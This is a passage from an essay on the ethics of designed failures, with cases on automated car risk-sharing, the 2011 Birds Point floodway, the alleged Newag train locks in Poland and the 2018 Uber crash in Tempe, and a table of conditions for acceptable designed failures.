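Patrick Lin, a philosopher, and Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, described less artificial versions. In a case that Menon and Alexander take from Lin, an automated car keeps nearer to a small car than to a truck on its other side. Many human drivers do this. It reduces the risk to the automated car's passengers but moves some of that risk to the people in the small car. Designers could instead program a car to hit a vehicle with better crash protection rather than one with worse, or a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. This might reduce injuries in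 a single crash, but it would penalise people for protecting themselves and, if it became known, give riders a reason not to wear helmets.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving issued 20 rules in 2017. They forbid a car to choose between people by age, sex or physical condition when an accident is unavoidable, and they forbid offsetting one victim against another. Under the rules, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission also held that the parties who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people, which is close to the housebound patient's claim.

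In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) consider the trolley problem an unhelpful model for designers. Engineers try to make the car drive cautiously enough to avoid such dilemmas and, if a crash is unavoidable, to reduce the energy of the impact. The car also lacks the certainty built into the trolley problem. A network might give an object an 83% chance of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, so it would be reckless to let such a system choose a victim.

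Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made a related argument in 2016. In the trolley story, one person decides in a moment, knows exactly what will happen, and can ignore legal responsibility. Many people decide in advance how self-driving cars should behave, and they do so under uncertainty, with responsibility as a central concern. Nyholm and Smids accept that the cars raise a moral problem, but argue that verdicts about trolleys won't solve it.

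The subject matters even though dilemmas are rare, because cars distribute small risks all the time. Suppose that keeping a little further from trucks raises a car's chance of hitting a cyclist from 1 to 1.2 in 100 million passes. Nobody would notice the difference on one trip, but a fleet that passes cyclists 10 billion times a year would hit 120 of them instead of 100. Designers have to write a rule for where a faulty car stops, and that rule distributes risk in the same way. Over thousands of stops, it determines how much danger falls on passengers, drivers behind and patients, even though it involves no selected victim or last-second calculation.

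### The Birds Point floodway

Flood engineers faced a similar decision long before automated cars. The Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway is about 130,000 acres of Missouri farmland beside the Mississippi. Congress authorised it in 1928, the year after a disastrous flood. The government bought easements from the landowners that gave it a permanent right to flood their land.

The US Army Corps of Engineers used that right on the night of 2 May 2011. The river was close to overwhelming the defences of Cairo, Illinois, a town of about 2,800 people, and threatened levees elsewhere. Missouri had asked the courts to stop the Corps from flooding the farms, but the judges refused. The Corps blew a gap in the floodway's levee and let the water in, and the river at Cairo began to fall. About 200 people had to leave the floodway, and the water ruined around 100 homes.

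The levee failed on purpose to protect a larger system, and that decision compares well with the taxi's stop. People could see the flood coming and leave. The landowners or their predecessors had been paid for the easement, and anyone who later bought land in the floodway could find the easement in the records and offer less. The plan also specified the conditions for using the floodway and the officer who would decide.

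Flooding the floodway is harder to classify under double effect. The Corps had to flood the fields to lower the river, so the flooding was a means. But it didn't need anyone to lose a home, and the plan would have worked better if the floodway had been empty. This raises what philosophers call the problem of closeness. A harm may be so closely tied to the intended means that separating the two seems contrived. If the Corps can excuse the loss of the houses by saying it intended only the water, the same reasoning could be used to excuse many other harms.

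Consent also looks weaker on closer inspection. Paying landowners around 1930 did nothing for people who were tenants in 2011. The flood destroyed Pinhook, a small village. Black farmers had founded it in the 1940s, partly because white landowners would not sell them land in safer places. The land they bought was subject to the easement, but they had so few alternatives that it is a stretch to say they freely accepted the risk. Cairo was also a poor and mostly Black town, so this was not simply a case of richer people flooding poorer ones. It does show that when a legal right was bought long ago, the people who live with the result may not have been paid or have freely agreed to it.

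### The Polish trains that would not start

In 2022, some Impuls trains, which the Polish manufacturer Newag builds for regional railways, would not start after repairs in independent workshops. The repair firm SPS worked with Dragon Sector, a group of ethical hackers, who examined the software. In late 2023 the group announced it had found code that locked the trains under certain conditions.

According to Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie*, one alleged trigger was a train spending ten days at the GPS position of a rival workshop. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), an article hostile to Newag, describes another trigger, a counter of the days a train had stood out of service. According to Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*, the news site Onet also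 reported that trains would not start after travelling a million kilometres, and that several stopped working after 21 November 2022 for no visible reason.

Newag denies all this. Its white paper, *Biała księga chronologia* (2025), maintains that its software has never contained anything designed to make its products age. According to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*, Newag also says that an audit it commissioned from an expert at a research institution did not confirm the alleged mechanisms. Neither side's evidence is disinterested, since Newag chose its auditor and SPS competes with Newag for repair work.

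Newag has taken the dispute to court. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that its copyright suit against SPS and members of Dragon Sector opened on 28 August 2024, and that Newag has conceded that the hackers did not modify the trains' software. Dragon Sector had already said so in a statement quoted by Railway Technology. By March 2026, according to Spider's Web, Newag was claiming more than 6.4 million zlotys in Warsaw, for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and for the trains' lost time, according to Krechetov and Savenkova in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. Poland's competition authority and prosecutors have also taken up the matter. Newag has asked parliament to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, an MP, so that it can take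 her to court over her statements about the trains.

The allegations had not been proven in court as of March 2026, but supposing they are true is a useful way to test the arguments. A train that won't leave a workshop hurts nobody directly, and its controls may be in a safe state. But the stop would avert no danger. The lock would win the maker repair contracts by causing the railway a loss, so it would serve no purpose if the train started normally. It could work only as long as the railways didn't know about it.

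A manufacturer could defend a lock that responds to unsuitable parts rather than to the train's GPS position, which shows who is doing the repair but not whether the brakes work. Newag's white paper describes a case in which another company's replacement brake discs meant a train no longer met essential safety requirements. Refusing to run with unsuitable discs would be an ordinary fail-safe if the contract stated the rule and any qualified workshop could reset the lock.

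### Who takes the blame?

When a designed failure harms someone, the person nearest to it may take the blame for a choice others made. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system, despite having little control, may absorb the moral and legal blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

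In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reconstructs the crash from official reports and other documents. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. It recognised an emergency at 1.2 seconds, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms, so the car did nothing until 0.2 seconds before impact. It then sounded an alarm but still didn't brake hard, because Uber had left emergency braking to the operator once a crash was imminent and had disabled the car maker's own emergency brake.

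At 39 mph, a car covers about 3.5 metres in 0.2 seconds. No human can take over in that time, and drivers in takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average. Herzberg would have been clear of the car if she had walked another 2.1 feet, which takes about half a second. A car that braked when it first recognised the emergency might therefore have missed her or hit her much more slowly.

Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

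The operator was partly to blame. She had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and according to records, her phone was streaming a television show. An attentive operator would probably have seen Herzberg well before the alarm. But Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one five months earlier, had no system to check that the remaining operator was watching, and had no safety management system or dedicated safety manager. The operator's negligence doesn't reduce the company's. Elish's idea is most useful as a warning that investigators may stop looking once they have blamed the operator, but it can't show that the operator in any given case was innocent.

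Remote assistants could end up in the same position. If an assistant with 50 cars waiting gives a hurried answer that leaves a taxi in front of an ambulance, the log will contain the assistant's name but not that of whoever decided how many assistants to employ.

Sometimes it may be hard to blame anyone. Burton and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap", which arises when people helped to cause a harm but don't meet the usual conditions for deserving blame for it. One condition is control, meaning that what happened reflected the person's intentions. The other is knowledge of the action and its likely consequences, though careless ignorance is no excuse. The makers of a machine that learns from data and makes its own decisions in unpredictable surroundings may meet neither condition, since they may be unable to foresee its behaviour or explain it afterwards. Burton and colleagues also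 describe a "liability gap", in which injured people bear their own losses because nobody is legally bound to pay.

Some philosophers doubt that the responsibility gap is real. Nyholm argues that an automated car acts under the supervision of people who set its goals and can stop or change it, so they are responsible for what it does. Daniel Tigard argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with such machines. Their case is particularly strong for designed failures. Somebody wrote the rule that stops the taxi, and the company can learn from its records how often the cars block ambulances, so it has both control and knowledge. The gap is more plausible for what triggers the rule, for example when a learned component mistakes running over a pedestrian for a side impact, as in the Cruise collision, although people still decided to let that component trigger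 a manoeuvre.

As a partial remedy, Burton and colleagues propose that teams of engineers, lawyers and others work through difficult cases during design, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle. The team compares its judgements about these cases with its general principles and revises either until they agree, a method the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. This would give manufacturers more control over the intended behaviour, though Burton and colleagues accept that it doesn't cover what happens after the design is finished. They also want participants who would not gain personally from the outcome. That may not be enough, because a disinterested team can reach a coherent view without thinking of ambulance patients, so the team should include someone from the ambulance service.

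The law can decide who is legally responsible before philosophers agree on who deserves blame. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every self-driving car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the car drives. It also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is driving itself. This removes much of the moral crumple zone, at least inside the car. The Act does less for the patient, who would still have to show that the delay, not the illness, caused the harm.

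### Conditions for an acceptable designed failure

The arguments give different reasons why harm matters, but they lead to much the same conditions. The table applies these conditions to the floodway, the taxi and the Polish trains. The last column shows how they apply if the allegations against Newag are true.

| Condition | Birds Point floodway | Taxi that stops in its lane | Newag trains, if the allegations are true |
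|---|---|---|---|
| Lower total risk | Yes, for human life | Probably, if driving on is dangerous enough | No, because there was no danger to avert |
| No safer alternative | Courts declined to stop the Corps as the river rose | Not met if the car could reach the kerb | Not met, because the trains could have run |
| Disclosure | Easements in public records | Depends on what the company publishes | None |
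| A say or compensation for those exposed | Payment to owners, little for later tenants | Usually neither | Neither |
| A named party answerable | The Corps | The company, if the law names it | The maker denies that the locks exist |

The second condition is the least disputed in principle, since nobody defends needless harm, but people disagree about how much a company must spend to avoid it. They could argue at length, for example, about whether the cost of 20 extra remote assistants is "grossly disproportionate".

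A company can fairly argue that publishing every condition that stops its driverless cars would help people to stop them. In 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a driverless car, and did this in protest. A company could still tell the public what its cars do after a fault and give the exact triggers to a regulator, who can check them without making them public.

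The hardest question is whether the people exposed to the harm must have a say. A company can't ask every pedestrian and patient for consent, and giving each of them a veto would block safer designs as well as dangerous ones. Elected authorities can decide on their behalf, but it then matters which authority decides. In California it is the state, so a city has little power over the driverless cars its ambulances have to get past.

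Compensation is easier to arrange, but it can't make up for a death, and proving what caused one is slow and uncertain. A company could instead pay a fixed sum whenever one of its cars delays an ambulance by more than a few minutes, whatever happens to the patient. The payments would have to be large, because if they were cheaper than tow trucks, a company might treat them as a fee for blocking the road.
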